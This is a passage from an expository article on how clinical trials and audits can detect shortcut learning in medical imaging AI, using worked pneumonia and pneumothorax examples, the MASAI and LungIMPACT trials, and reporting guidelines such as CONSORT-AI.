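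A care endpoint can also be the same for a model that uses signs of disease and one that doesn't. In the pneumonia example with 1,000 patients, the scanner rule and the lung model each flagged 240 patients, 160 of whom had pneumonia. Suppose a hospital uses one of them to sort the worklist, the queue of images waiting for a radiologist. Without sorting, patients with pneumonia have an average position of about 500. With the flagged images first, the 160 flagged patients with pneumonia have an average position of about 120. The other 40 are among the remaining 760 images, at an average position of about 620. The average for all 200 patients with pneumonia is (160 × 120 + 40 × 620) / 200 = 220 with either model.

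The software does shorten waiting times, even though its rule ignores the lungs. Ward doctors already know which patients are too ill to leave their beds and need portable X-rays, but the order of the radiologist's queue doesn't reflect this until the software sorts the images. The hospital could shorten these waits without a neural network by reading portable X-rays first. A trial could test this by adding a third group of patients whose images are sorted by scanner type alone. The faster reports might also make no difference to treatment, because doctors often start antibiotics for very ill patients without waiting for a radiologist.

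A trial can find no benefit even when the model does not rely on a shortcut, so it would also be a mistake to treat a null result as a sign of one. The lung model would not shorten time to treatment in a hospital where doctors recognise most pneumothoraces at the bedside and insert drains before the X-ray. Nor would it help if radiologists ignored its flags, or if patients whose X-rays had been reported then had to wait for someone qualified to insert a drain. A small trial might also miss a real benefit.

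### Accuracy as a surrogate, and the demand for a pathway

Genin and Grote approach the same problem through the theory of clinical trials. Ideally, they say, a trial establishes that a treatment had a meaningful effect on health, for instance on survival or recovery time. A diagnostic model only gives the clinician a second opinion, which the clinician may ignore or which may not change the treatment. Because the model affects health so indirectly, researchers are tempted to measure diagnostic accuracy instead. Accuracy then serves as a surrogate endpoint, a result that is easier to measure and stands in for the effect on health.

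Genin and Grote see some merit in this surrogate, because a correct diagnosis can itself benefit a patient by sparing them a long series of further tests. Their main worry is overtreatment. In two randomised trials, in 2019 and 2020, a system that helps doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy increased the detection of small and very small polyps, whose importance for preventing bowel cancer is debatable. Yet finding a polyp is likely to lead to further procedures, which may harm the patient. A finer measure of accuracy could in principle distinguish disease that will affect the patient from disease that won't, but Genin and Grote think current image-based systems can't make that prognosis.

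Detecting a harmless polyp, like detecting a pneumothorax that already has a drain, is correct but leaves the patient no better off. An accuracy endpoint counts both the same as a detection that leads to treatment. The polyp example is not shortcut learning, though, because the polyp is real.

Genin and Grote don't think a care endpoint is enough either. They want any trial of AI to show how, if at all, the assistance changed decisions about diagnosis or treatment. In a drug trial this is simple, because one group took the drug and the other took a placebo. In an AI trial, researchers might have to build statistical models that predict the decisions made in each group, then compare the models. If patients do better, the researchers should check whether the improvement is stable over time, across types of patient and across clinicians with different experience.

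Philosophers of medicine have argued that statistical evidence for a treatment needs support from a plausible biological mechanism. Genin and Grote apply this demand to AI, where the mechanism is "an institutional and procedural pathway". Identifying it requires combining statistics with sociological and ethnographic methods, such as observing how staff use the system.

Tracing the model's effect on decisions would help considerably with the drain detector, because researchers would find no untreated patient whose care had changed and would probably start looking at what it was flagging. It would help less with the scanner rule, where they would find a complete and convincing pathway: radiologists opened the images of sicker patients earlier and reported them sooner. That account would be true but would not reveal the shortcut, because it describes what people did with the flags, not what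 produced them.

Recent guidance also recommends measuring more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, recommends that researchers specify in advance the mechanism by which they expect a benefit and measure it directly. It concludes that these systems have been shown to change what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on measuring the performance of imaging AI, makes care endpoints the primary measures for prospective trials, with accuracy as a complement. These endpoints include mortality, waiting time for treatment and the rate of cancers that appear between screening rounds. It also warns that some of these data take years to collect, which helps explain why researchers so often settle for accuracy.

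### What randomised trials have measured

Several reviews have counted the endpoints used in trials of medical AI. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) found 41 published randomised trials, with a median of 294 participants. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86, of which 59 tested systems for medical imaging, mostly endoscopy video. *Ongoing and planned Randomized Controlled Trials of AI in medicine* (Andreoletti, Senkalfa and Blasimme, 2024) used registry data on 127 trials that were planned or unfinished in February 2024.

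Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) published the newest count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the study that HealthDay summarised. They classified the endpoints for the 34 devices with a registered trial. Most of the studies they found were observational, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from the other counts.

| Review | Trials | Single site | Endpoints, as the reviewers classified them |
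|---|---|---|---|
| Plana and colleagues | 41 published | 51% | 83% clinical |
| Han and colleagues | 86 published | 63% | 54% diagnostic yield or performance |
| Andreoletti and colleagues | 127 planned or unfinished | 57% (another 17% didn't say) | 56% operational, such as accuracy; 44% clinical |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 34 registered, linked to US-authorised devices | Not given | 82% accuracy or another surrogate; 9% process; 9% patient-centred |

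Reviews differ widely in the share of trials they report as having a "clinical" or "patient-centred" endpoint, from 9% to 83%, and much of that range comes from how they define the term. Of the 34 trials that Plana and colleagues classed as clinical, 12 aimed to find more polyps or adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer). Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only results such as survival, serious illness and quality of life. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of randomised trials published up to April 2025, lists diagnostic accuracy as an example of a clinical outcome. Readers therefore have to check what a trial measured, whatever its label, to know whether it could have exposed a drain detector.

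Han and colleagues also broke down the results by endpoint. Of the 46 trials that measured diagnostic yield or performance, 34 (74%) reported a significant improvement, as did 15 of the 18 trials (83%) that measured the management of care. The higher figure for care management is only weak evidence against the idea that shortcuts in imaging models often produce accuracy without benefit, because those trials included systems that don't read images, such as ones that adjust insulin doses or warn of low blood pressure during surgery. Han and colleagues also caution that publication bias probably affects the results as a whole.

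Two other findings matter more for shortcuts. Plana and colleagues report that 38 of the 41 trials did not analyse the errors of the system they tested, although a reporting guideline for AI trials calls for this. Researchers would be most likely to notice during such an analysis that nearly all the patients a pneumothorax model missed had no drain. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined, only 9 reported any results by subgroup, most commonly by sex or age. Those are patient characteristics, and matching hip fracture patients on age and sex had not revealed the shortcut.

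Radiology has particularly little evidence of this kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 3 of 1,059 authorised radiology devices to a registered trial. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, covered 21 studies. One was a randomised trial, and none of the 21 assessed patient outcomes.

The high share of single-site trials makes favourable results harder to interpret. Trials of AI in stomach endoscopy may illustrate this. *Endoscopic Diagnosis of Chronic Atrophic Gastritis and Early Gastric Cancer* describes a trial at one centre in which AI reduced the share of missed growths from 27.3% to 6.1%. The gain was far smaller in another trial it describes, which had 29,514 patients in 24 hospitals. Doctors found growths in 1.42% of patients with AI and 1.25% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.25).

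A cue that was useful only at the first centre could explain part of this contrast, but so could the difference in trial design. In the single-centre trial, each patient had two examinations in a row, one with AI and one without, which measures missed growths much more directly than comparing detection rates between different patients.

The larger trial also shows that an accuracy endpoint depends on the quality of its reference diagnosis. The figures of 1.42% and 1.25% come from an expert review of the tissue samples. In the original pathology reports, the rates were 4.06% and 3.57%, and the difference was marginally significant (*p* = 0.03). The review rejected nearly two-thirds of the growths in those reports, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

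### MASAI: fewer readings and no more missed cancers

The largest recent trial with a care endpoint is MASAI, which tested AI in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

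The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This endpoint measures patient care because it counts women for whom screening failed, but researchers have to wait for the cancers to appear.

The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not more than 20% worse. The upper end of the interval is 18% worse, so the trial met that standard, but it did not show that AI was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes AI as reducing later cancer diagnoses by 12%, but the interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

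Accuracy improved more clearly. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (*p* = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. However, sensitivity can rise without any fall in interval cancers, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI increased cancer detection by 29% in an earlier result from the same trial. If the interval cancer rate had not changed, that increase alone would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%.

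So sensitivity could have risen even if the additional cancers would never have caused symptoms, and treating such cancers is the overtreatment that worries Genin and Grote. More reassuringly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger or had spread to surrounding tissue (38 against 48), although the researchers present these comparisons as descriptive only.

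MASAI is fairly good evidence that the software doesn't merely repeat what clinicians already know. Most women who attend screening have no suspected cancer, so doctors have had little reason to leave a mark or start a treatment that the software could detect. Radiologists using the software also found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, which would be hard to explain if the software supplied no new information about the breast.

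The software could still have relied partly on a cue such as the type of mammography machine. At least one radiologist read every mammogram and could have corrected some of the software's errors. The software might also have been less useful on some machines than on others without changing the overall result. The secondary outcomes in the final analysis include sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer, but not by machine or screening site. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities. It appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

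### LungIMPACT: faster reports and no faster diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. It had a null result, probably for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, the trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024 at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England and used software called qXR. The patients were adults whose family doctors had requested an X-ray.

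*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports results for 93,326 X-rays from a trial that randomised days instead of patients, so the software sorted the queue on some days but not others. The main endpoints were the time from X-ray to a computed tomography (CT) scan, which shows the lungs in more detail, and to a diagnosis of lung cancer.

| Measure | With AI sorting | Without AI sorting |
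|---|---|---|
| Median time to CT | 53 days | 53 days |
| Median time to CT, for scans within 14 days of the X-ray | 8 days | 8 days |
| Median time to diagnosis, for the 558 people with lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |
| Median time to a radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |

The last row comes from *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, a statement by University Hospitals Birmingham, one of the participating trusts. The statement also reports that referral rates, the start of treatment and cancer stage were similar in both groups.

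The software sped up X-ray reporting, as intended, but that step was too short for the gain to matter. Radiologists typically reported an X-ray within about two days even without AI sorting, while the typical wait for a CT scan was more than seven weeks. Even a perfect model with instant reports could have saved most patients only those two days. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, points out that the trial tested only prioritisation and left the usual care pathway unchanged.

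In an earlier trial, described in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), specially trained radiographers reported X-rays on the spot, without AI. This halved the time to a lung cancer diagnosis, which the researchers attribute to rapid progress to CT. The LungIMPACT investigators concluded that hospitals should not use AI to sort chest X-rays in this context. That advice seems sound regardless of how the software recognises an abnormal lung.

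LungIMPACT could reveal little about whether qXR uses a shortcut. According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, radiologists would still see the software's output on days when it didn't sort the queue. Both groups therefore had its help finding cancer, and they differed in the order of the queue. A model that relied partly on a cue could have shortened the reporting time without changing the wait for a CT scan, and so could a model that detected tumours. The null result therefore doesn't show that qXR uses a shortcut, nor do the faster reports show that it doesn't.

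The trial did include a qualitative study, described in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, that is close to the inquiry Genin and Grote want. Between September 2022 and January 2024, researchers visited the sites, interviewed staff and innovators, and held workshops with patients and members of the public. This kind of work can show where a pathway is delayed, which the figures for reporting time and CT also suggest. It is less suited to finding out what the software responds to in an image, because the software's users can't see that either.

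The trial's abstract lists outcomes that include the software's accuracy and its agreement with radiologists' reports, but no comparison between the five trusts or their scanners. Because the software was available in both groups, the researchers could make that comparison for accuracy using X-rays from every day of the trial, regardless of how long patients waited for a CT scan.

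## Recording the cue and analysing where it disagrees with the disease

Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on different scanners without changing anyone's care, as those running LungIMPACT could have done. For each X-ray, they need a record of the machine that took it, the model's output and a reliable diagnosis. They can then look separately at the disagreement cases, patients who have the disease but not the cue, or the cue but not the disease. Following the cue gives the wrong answer for all of these patients.

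In the pneumonia trial of 1,000 patients, the pooled results gave two equations for four unknowns, so they couldn't show whether a model used the scanner as a cue. Once staff record which scanner took each X-ray, researchers can measure all four unknowns. The trial has 120 disagreement cases, made up of 40 patients with pneumonia who were X-rayed on the fixed machine and 80 patients without pneumonia who were X-rayed on a portable one. The table gives the average number of correct answers for the scanner rule, the lung model and a mixed model that follows the scanner in 30% of cases (*w* = 0.3).

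| Patients | Number | Scanner rule correct | Lung model correct | Mixed model correct (*w* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable | 160 | 160 | 128 | 137.6 |
| Pneumonia, fixed (disagreement) | 40 | 0 | 32 | 22.4 |
| No pneumonia, portable (disagreement) | 80 | 0 | 72 | 50.4 |
| No pneumonia, fixed | 720 | 720 | 648 | 669.6 |
| All disagreement cases | 120 | 0 | 104 | 72.8 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 880 | 880 | 880 |

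In a real trial, nobody has a pure lung model for comparison. Researchers would instead compare the model's results on portable and fixed images, separately for patients with and without pneumonia. As before, *a* and *b* are its sensitivities on portable and fixed images, and *c* and *d* are the shares of patients without pneumonia whom it wrongly flags on each. For a mixed model,

*a* − *b* = [*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*)] − 0.8(1 − *w*) = *w*

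*c* − *d* = [*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*)] − 0.1(1 − *w*) = *w*

With *w* = 0.3, the model detects 86% of pneumonia cases on images from portable scanners and 56% on images from fixed ones. It wrongly flags 37% of patients without pneumonia on portable scanners and 7% on fixed ones. Each 30-point gap estimates how much the model relies on the scanner.

The protocol should name the suspected cue and the planned comparison before anyone sees the results. The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues had no such plan. They calculated how well a patient's hospital alone would predict pneumonia only after outside reviewers had commented on their analysis. A trial can plan the same calculation with the scanner in place of the hospital. If a rule based only on the scanner matches the model's sensitivity and specificity, those results are not evidence that the model uses findings in the lungs.

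After a randomised trial, researchers can also run the model on the control group's images, when its output can no longer affect those patients' care. This takes little extra work and can double the number of cases available for analysis in which the cue and the disease disagree.

### How many patients the analysis needs

When a cue predicts the disease well, the two disagree in few patients, so estimates based on those patients are imprecise. If the lung model detects 32 of the 40 patients with pneumonia on the fixed machine, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%. The interval for all 200 patients with pneumonia is narrower, from about 74% to 85%. The mixed model would detect about 22 of the 40, with an interval from 40% to 69%, which slightly overlaps the lung model's.

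The 80 patients without pneumonia who had portable X-rays are more informative. The lung model wrongly flags about 8 of them and the mixed model about 30, a difference that chance would rarely produce. False alarms may be a clearer sign of a shortcut than missed disease, which trials of diagnostic models often concentrate on.

Detecting a weaker shortcut requires a larger trial. Suppose the model follows the scanner in only a tenth of cases. For a 90% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,300 patients if they compared only those with pneumonia, but about 2,100 if they compared only those without it.

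The number of patients also grows as the cue-disease link tightens. Let *q* be the share of pneumonia patients who have a portable X-ray. To include *n* pneumonia patients without one, a trial in which 20% of patients have pneumonia must recruit about

*N* = *n* / [0.2 × (1 − *q*)]

Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points either way requires *n* = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246.

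| Pneumonia patients with a portable X-ray | Pneumonia patients without one, per 1,000 recruited | Recruits needed to include 40 | Recruits needed to include 246 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 1,000 | 6,150 |
| 90% | 20 | 2,000 | 12,300 |
| 95% | 10 | 4,000 | 24,600 |
| 99% | 2 | 20,000 | 123,000 |
| 100% | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

Recruiting only patients scanned on the fixed machine would reduce the number needed to find 246 pneumonia cases on that machine from 6,150 to about 4,700. The number stays high because only 40 of the 760 patients on the fixed machine have pneumonia. Staff know the scanner at once but learn the diagnosis later, so they can't recruit only the patients with pneumonia.

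If every patient with pneumonia had a portable X-ray but some other patients did too, the researchers could still compare false alarms. If no other patients had one, there would be no disagreement cases, and the scanner rule would be right about all 1,000 patients. The mixed model would have a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 93%, and so would a somewhat better lung model that ignored the scanner. The researchers could not tell those two models apart, however many patients they studied at that hospital.

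Recording errors also matter more as the link between scanner and disease gets stronger. Suppose staff record the wrong scanner for 5% of patients. With the original figures, they would list 46 pneumonia patients under the fixed machine, 8 of whom really had portable X-rays. The scanner rule would flag those 8, so it would appear to detect 17% of pneumonia on the fixed machine instead of none. If 99% of pneumonia patients had portable X-rays, about 10 of the 12 listed under the fixed machine would be recorded wrongly, and the gap in detection between the scanners would look far smaller than it is.

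### Hospitals where the link differs

A trial can get more disagreement cases without more patients by including a hospital that uses its scanners differently. Suppose a second hospital takes portable X-rays of 40% of patients whether or not they have pneumonia, perhaps because its fixed machine is far from some wards. If 200 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia, 120 patients with pneumonia are X-rayed on the fixed machine and 320 without it on the portable one, giving 440 disagreement cases instead of 120.

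The scanner rule would have a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 60% there. The lung model would still have 80% and 90%. For the mixed model,

sensitivity = 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%

specificity = 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90% = 81%

A sensitivity of 68% in 200 patients has a confidence interval from about 61% to 74%, so the fall from 80% would be hard to attribute to chance. The pooled results at this hospital would expose a problem even if nobody had recorded the scanner.

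They would not identify the cause, since the second hospital might have poorer images or different patients. To test the scanner explanation, researchers can use the detection rates from the first hospital to predict the result at the second. The mixed model detected 86% of pneumonia cases on portable images and 56% on fixed ones. With 40% of patients on portable scanners, it should detect 0.4 × 86% + 0.6 × 56% = 68% at the second hospital. If the rate for each type of scanner is the same at both hospitals, the change in scanner use accounts for the whole fall. If the model does worse on both types, something else must have contributed.

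Before the trial begins, researchers can look for contrasting sites by using existing records to count how many patients with and without the disease have the cue. A contrasting site for surgical ink might be a clinic that photographs moles before the dermatologist examines them, and one for chest drains might be a hospital that leaves more small pneumothoraces to heal without a drain.

The sites must also diagnose the disease in the same way. Zech and colleagues labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two collections. In a trial, such a difference could look like a change in the model's accuracy. The researchers should also report each hospital's results separately. If they combined the two hospitals in this example, the mixed model's sensitivity would be 74%, and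 a reader might conclude that the model was slightly disappointing without noticing that it relied on the scanner.

### When patients with the cue are sicker

A gap between scanners can appear even if the model examines only the lungs, since patients confined to bed may have more extensive and more visible pneumonia. Suppose a model ignores the scanner and detects 90% of extensive pneumonia and 50% of mild pneumonia. The 200 patients with pneumonia might divide as follows:

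| Scanner | Extensive pneumonia detected | Mild pneumonia detected | All pneumonia detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 126 of 140 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 136 of 160 (85%) |
| Fixed | 9 of 10 (90%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The overall gap is 25 points, close to the 30 points of a model that follows the scanner in 30% of cases. It disappears when the researchers compare patients with equally severe disease. A trial with several levels of severity *s* can average the gaps:

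adjusted gap = Σ P(*S* = *s* | *Y* = 1) × [P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *C* = 1, *S* = *s*) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *C* = 0, *S* = *s*)]

Adjusting for severity means calculating the difference in sensitivity between scanners at each level of severity, then averaging those differences with more weight on levels with more patients. This removes one source of confusion, but it splits the patients into smaller groups and requires patients at each level on both scanners. In the example, only 10 patients with extensive pneumonia were scanned on the fixed machine. Detecting 9 of those 10 gives a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 98%.

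The severity score should come from information that doesn't depend on the model, such as the patient's blood oxygen or a CT scan. A crude score only partly solves the problem, because patients with "extensive" pneumonia on the wards may still be sicker than patients with the same score in the radiology department.

Patients without pneumonia offer a partly independent check. Pneumonia severity can't explain why a model wrongly flags more of them on portable images. Other illnesses might, because patients confined to bed may have heart failure or fluid in the lungs that looks like pneumonia. Still, similar gaps between portable and other images in patients with and without pneumonia would be better evidence of a shortcut than a gap in either group alone.

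Confounding can also hide a shortcut. Portable images are often of lower quality, and if the lung-reading part of the mixed model detected only 60% of pneumonia on them instead of 80%, the gap among pneumonia patients would shrink from 30 points to 16. A small gap in a trial is therefore weak evidence against a shortcut unless the researchers know how image quality differs between the scanners.

Even after adjustment, the comparison depends on patients whom doctors sent to different scanners for reasons the record may not capture. The comparison can therefore make it more or less plausible that the model relies on the cue, but establishing whether it does would require changing the cue while keeping the patient the same.

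### Whether hospitals have the record

Analysing results by cue requires knowing which patients had the cue. Existing datasets vary greatly in whether they record this. At Mount Sinai, 39,574 of 42,396 chest X-rays (93%) had a label showing whether the scanner was portable, and about 98% of the portable ones also had the department recorded. That would be enough for the comparison in the pneumonia example. In the Indiana collection from the same study, even the patient's sex was available for only 1,122 of 3,807 X-rays. The NIH collection does not record which images were portable.

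These few research collections do not establish how often hospitals keep such records, but they do show that researchers can't assume the relevant detail is available. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) argue that hospitals differ so much in how they collect and label this information that tracking every potential shortcut is impractical. They consider accurate labels too expensive to obtain across many hospitals even for known cues, so they propose a training method that needs careful labels for only a small set of images.

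Their argument is weaker for a prospective trial. Developers who train on hundreds of thousands of old images are limited to the details that survive, whereas a trial's designers can ask staff to record the scanner, the department and whether a drain is present from the first patient. A trial is also usually much smaller than a training set. Adding a tick box to a form takes far less work than reviewing old images by hand, which is how Zech and colleagues noticed that images from the wards and the emergency department looked different.

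Grote points out that medical images usually contain too many potential confounders for developers to remove them all. Staff can't record them all either, so a trial can check only the cues that someone has suspected.

### What the reporting guidelines require

CONSORT-AI, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI, extends the general CONSORT checklist for trial reports. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) describe its development in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. After two rounds of surveys, 31 participants met to vote on candidate items, which needed 80% support to be included. The final version added 14 items to the checklist, several of which are relevant to shortcut learning.

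Under item 19, researchers should describe any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors, or explain why they did no such analysis. In the pneumonia example, such an analysis could expose the scanner rule. Each of the three models makes 120 errors, but on different patients. All of the scanner rule's errors are disagreement cases, compared with about 47 of the mixed model's and 16 of the lung model's. Sorting the errors by scanner would make this pattern obvious.

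However, item 19 doesn't require researchers to sort errors by scanner or any other cue, and the guideline lets them define what counts as an error. It encourages them to explore differences between groups of patients, but they could comply by listing a few missed cases or explaining why they did no error analysis. Plana and colleagues found that most of the published medical AI trials they reviewed had not analysed the system's errors.

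Other items cover information needed for an analysis by cue. Researchers should describe how they acquired, selected and processed the images, so that readers can tell whether sites handled them in the same way. They should also report whether the system needed particular manufacturers' devices, how they dealt with poor-quality images and which version of the algorithm they used. These details would help readers judge whether a cue might be present, but readers would also need results broken down by scanner to calculate the model's sensitivity on each one.

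*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* presents SPIRIT-AI, a companion guideline from the same initiative that covers trial protocols. It is better to name a cue in the protocol than in the final report, because researchers who don't consider scanners until they write the report may find that nobody recorded which ones were used.

### Auditing a hip fracture model

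*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed procedure. An audit team first defines what the system is for and what benefit it should bring. The team then maps the system and the clinical task to find ways each could fail. It ranks these possible failures by how serious and frequent they would be and how easily staff would notice them. Next, it collects the data, the model and earlier test results. After testing the model, the team decides whether to restrict, change or withdraw it.

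The framework's testing stage includes two kinds of planned subgroup analysis. One uses characteristics that studies usually report, such as age and sex. The other uses groups specific to the task, such as those defined by the scanner used or by the presence of a chest drain or a surgical skin mark. These groups often have no labels, so the team may have to review the images and add them. The ranking of risks helps the team decide which labels are worth the effort.

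Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an algorithmic error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because the process is likely to cause errors later. By this definition, a pneumothorax model that responds to drains makes an error even when the patient has a pneumothorax. A list of wrong answers would omit those cases.

They warn that subgroup results are not reliable tests of a hypothesis, because the groups are small and examining many of them produces false alarms. If a team tested 20 unrelated cues that had no effect, each at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one apparently significant result. They recommend using subgroup analysis to find possible weaknesses and then confirming these in a large enough sample. A trial could do this by naming one or two cues from an earlier audit and recruiting enough cases where the cue and the disease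 disagree.

Randomised trials that measure patient outcomes may not routinely collect a confirmed diagnosis for every patient. Without one, researchers can't identify the cases where the scanner points to the wrong diagnosis, even if they carefully recorded which scanner was used. They would have to confirm the diagnosis in at least a sample of patients, including some whom the model had cleared.

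The framework's worked example is the Adelaide hip fracture model, whose accuracy held up when Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on hospital variables. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested it on 400 emergency X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, half of them showing a fracture. The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, and its error rate was 2.5%.

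A radiologist then examined every error and noticed that hips with abnormal bones were unusually common among them. The team searched all 400 images for such cases, including those the model had classified correctly, and found six, with either Paget's disease (a disorder that changes the structure of bone) or a severely deformed hip joint. The model was wrong about three of them. With so few cases, the error rate is very uncertain (the interval runs from about 19% to 81%). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers and present the audit as a way to discover possible failures.

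This was a weakness in unusual patients, not evidence of a shortcut, but the same steps would work for a cue. An auditor who noticed that most missed pneumothoraces had no drain would also have to label drains in the correctly classified images, because the pattern might otherwise only reflect how many patients had no drain.

The team also tested the model on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford. It still ranked the patients well, with an AUC of 0.980, not significantly lower than in Adelaide. But its scores were much lower than in Adelaide, so sensitivity at the original threshold fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The researchers judged that this would make the system clinically unusable at Stanford. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%.

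A difference in equipment might explain the lower scores, but so might many other differences between the hospitals. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues couldn't check whether the model's results varied between scanners in Adelaide, because the dataset did not include scanner models or imaging settings. They planned a randomised trial as their next step, in which staff could record the scanner for each new X-ray.

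## Changing the cue within a trial

Doctors send sicker patients to the portable scanner, even when staff carefully record which scanner was used. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the cue themselves. They can image the same patient with and without the cue, randomly assign which patients have it, or run the model before a clinician introduces it.

### Imaging the same patient twice

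In paired imaging, each patient serves as their own comparison. A clinic photographs a mole before and after a dermatologist marks the skin, much as Winkler's study compared the same moles with and without ink. To test a pneumonia model, staff would X-ray each patient on the fixed machine and, a few minutes later, on the portable one.

If *Ŷ*(1) is the model's output on the image with the cue and *Ŷ*(0) its output on the image without it, the trial estimates

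Δ = average of [*Ŷ*(1) − *Ŷ*(0)]

For the mixed model that follows the scanner in 30% of cases (*w* = 0.3), Δ equals *w*, or 30 percentage points. The flag rate rises from 7% to 37% among patients without pneumonia and from 56% to 86% among those with it. A comparison of recorded scanners gave the same gaps, but severity can't explain them here because both images show the same lungs. Since Δ depends only on the model's outputs, researchers can estimate it without knowing who has pneumonia.

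The usual test for such pairs is McNemar's, which uses only the patients whose two images received different answers. Let *u* be the number flagged only on the portable image and *v* the number flagged only on the fixed one. With *n* patients,

estimate of Δ = (*u* − *v*) / *n*

test statistic = (*u* − *v*)² / (*u* + *v*)

If the scanner has no effect, *u* and *v* should be roughly equal, and the statistic will exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time. Suppose the mixed model is run on both images of 100 patients without pneumonia, and its results on the two images are independent. It will flag about 34 patients only on the portable image and about 4 only on the fixed one. The statistic is 30² / 38, or about 24.

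For a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the trial needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (*d* − Δ²) / Δ²

patients, where *d* is the share whose two images receive different answers. For a model that follows the scanner in a tenth of cases, *d* is about 0.27 in the usual mix of patients, so *n* is about 270. Comparing recorded scanners required about 2,100 patients to detect the same shortcut. Paired imaging also works where recording can't, in a hospital where every patient with pneumonia, and nobody else, would ordinarily have a portable X-ray.

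Researchers should compare how many patients the model flags with each scanner, because the number of correct answers can stay the same even when the scanner affects the model's output. Suppose they use both scanners on 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without. On the portable images, the mixed model detects 30 more cases of pneumonia and wrongly flags 30 more patients without it. It flags 60 more patients in total but gives 149 correct answers with either scanner.

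*Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* (Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) shows a milder version of this problem in skin cancer diagnosis. It tested a commercial classifier on two pictures of each of 350 lesions, an ordinary close-up and one taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument used for the classifier's training images. The classifier was right about both pictures for 203 lesions, only the dermatoscope picture for 76 and only the close-up for 38. Accuracy was 11 points lower on close-ups, but the share of lesions flagged as malignant fell further, from 63% to 43%. The classifier missed 77 of the 195 malignant lesions on close-ups and 23 on dermatoscope pictures, but it also raised fewer false alarms on close-ups, which partly offset the loss in accuracy. Because the two pictures differ in magnification, lighting and much else,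 the study measures how well the classifier works on an unfamiliar type of photograph, not whether it relies on a particular cue.

A model can give different answers for two pictures of the same lesion even when the cue hasn't changed. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, a melanoma model gave inconsistent predictions for 24 of the 79 lesions (30%) with repeated images in one test set. If a clinic took one photograph before marking the skin and one after, it might blame the ink for changes that would have happened anyway. The clinic should instead take two photographs before marking, to measure the ordinary variation, and a third afterwards. Random variation moves answers in both directions, so it doesn't bias Δ, but it raises the number of patients needed. If 35% of pairs disagreed, the trial in the pneumonia example would need about 360 patients instead of 270.

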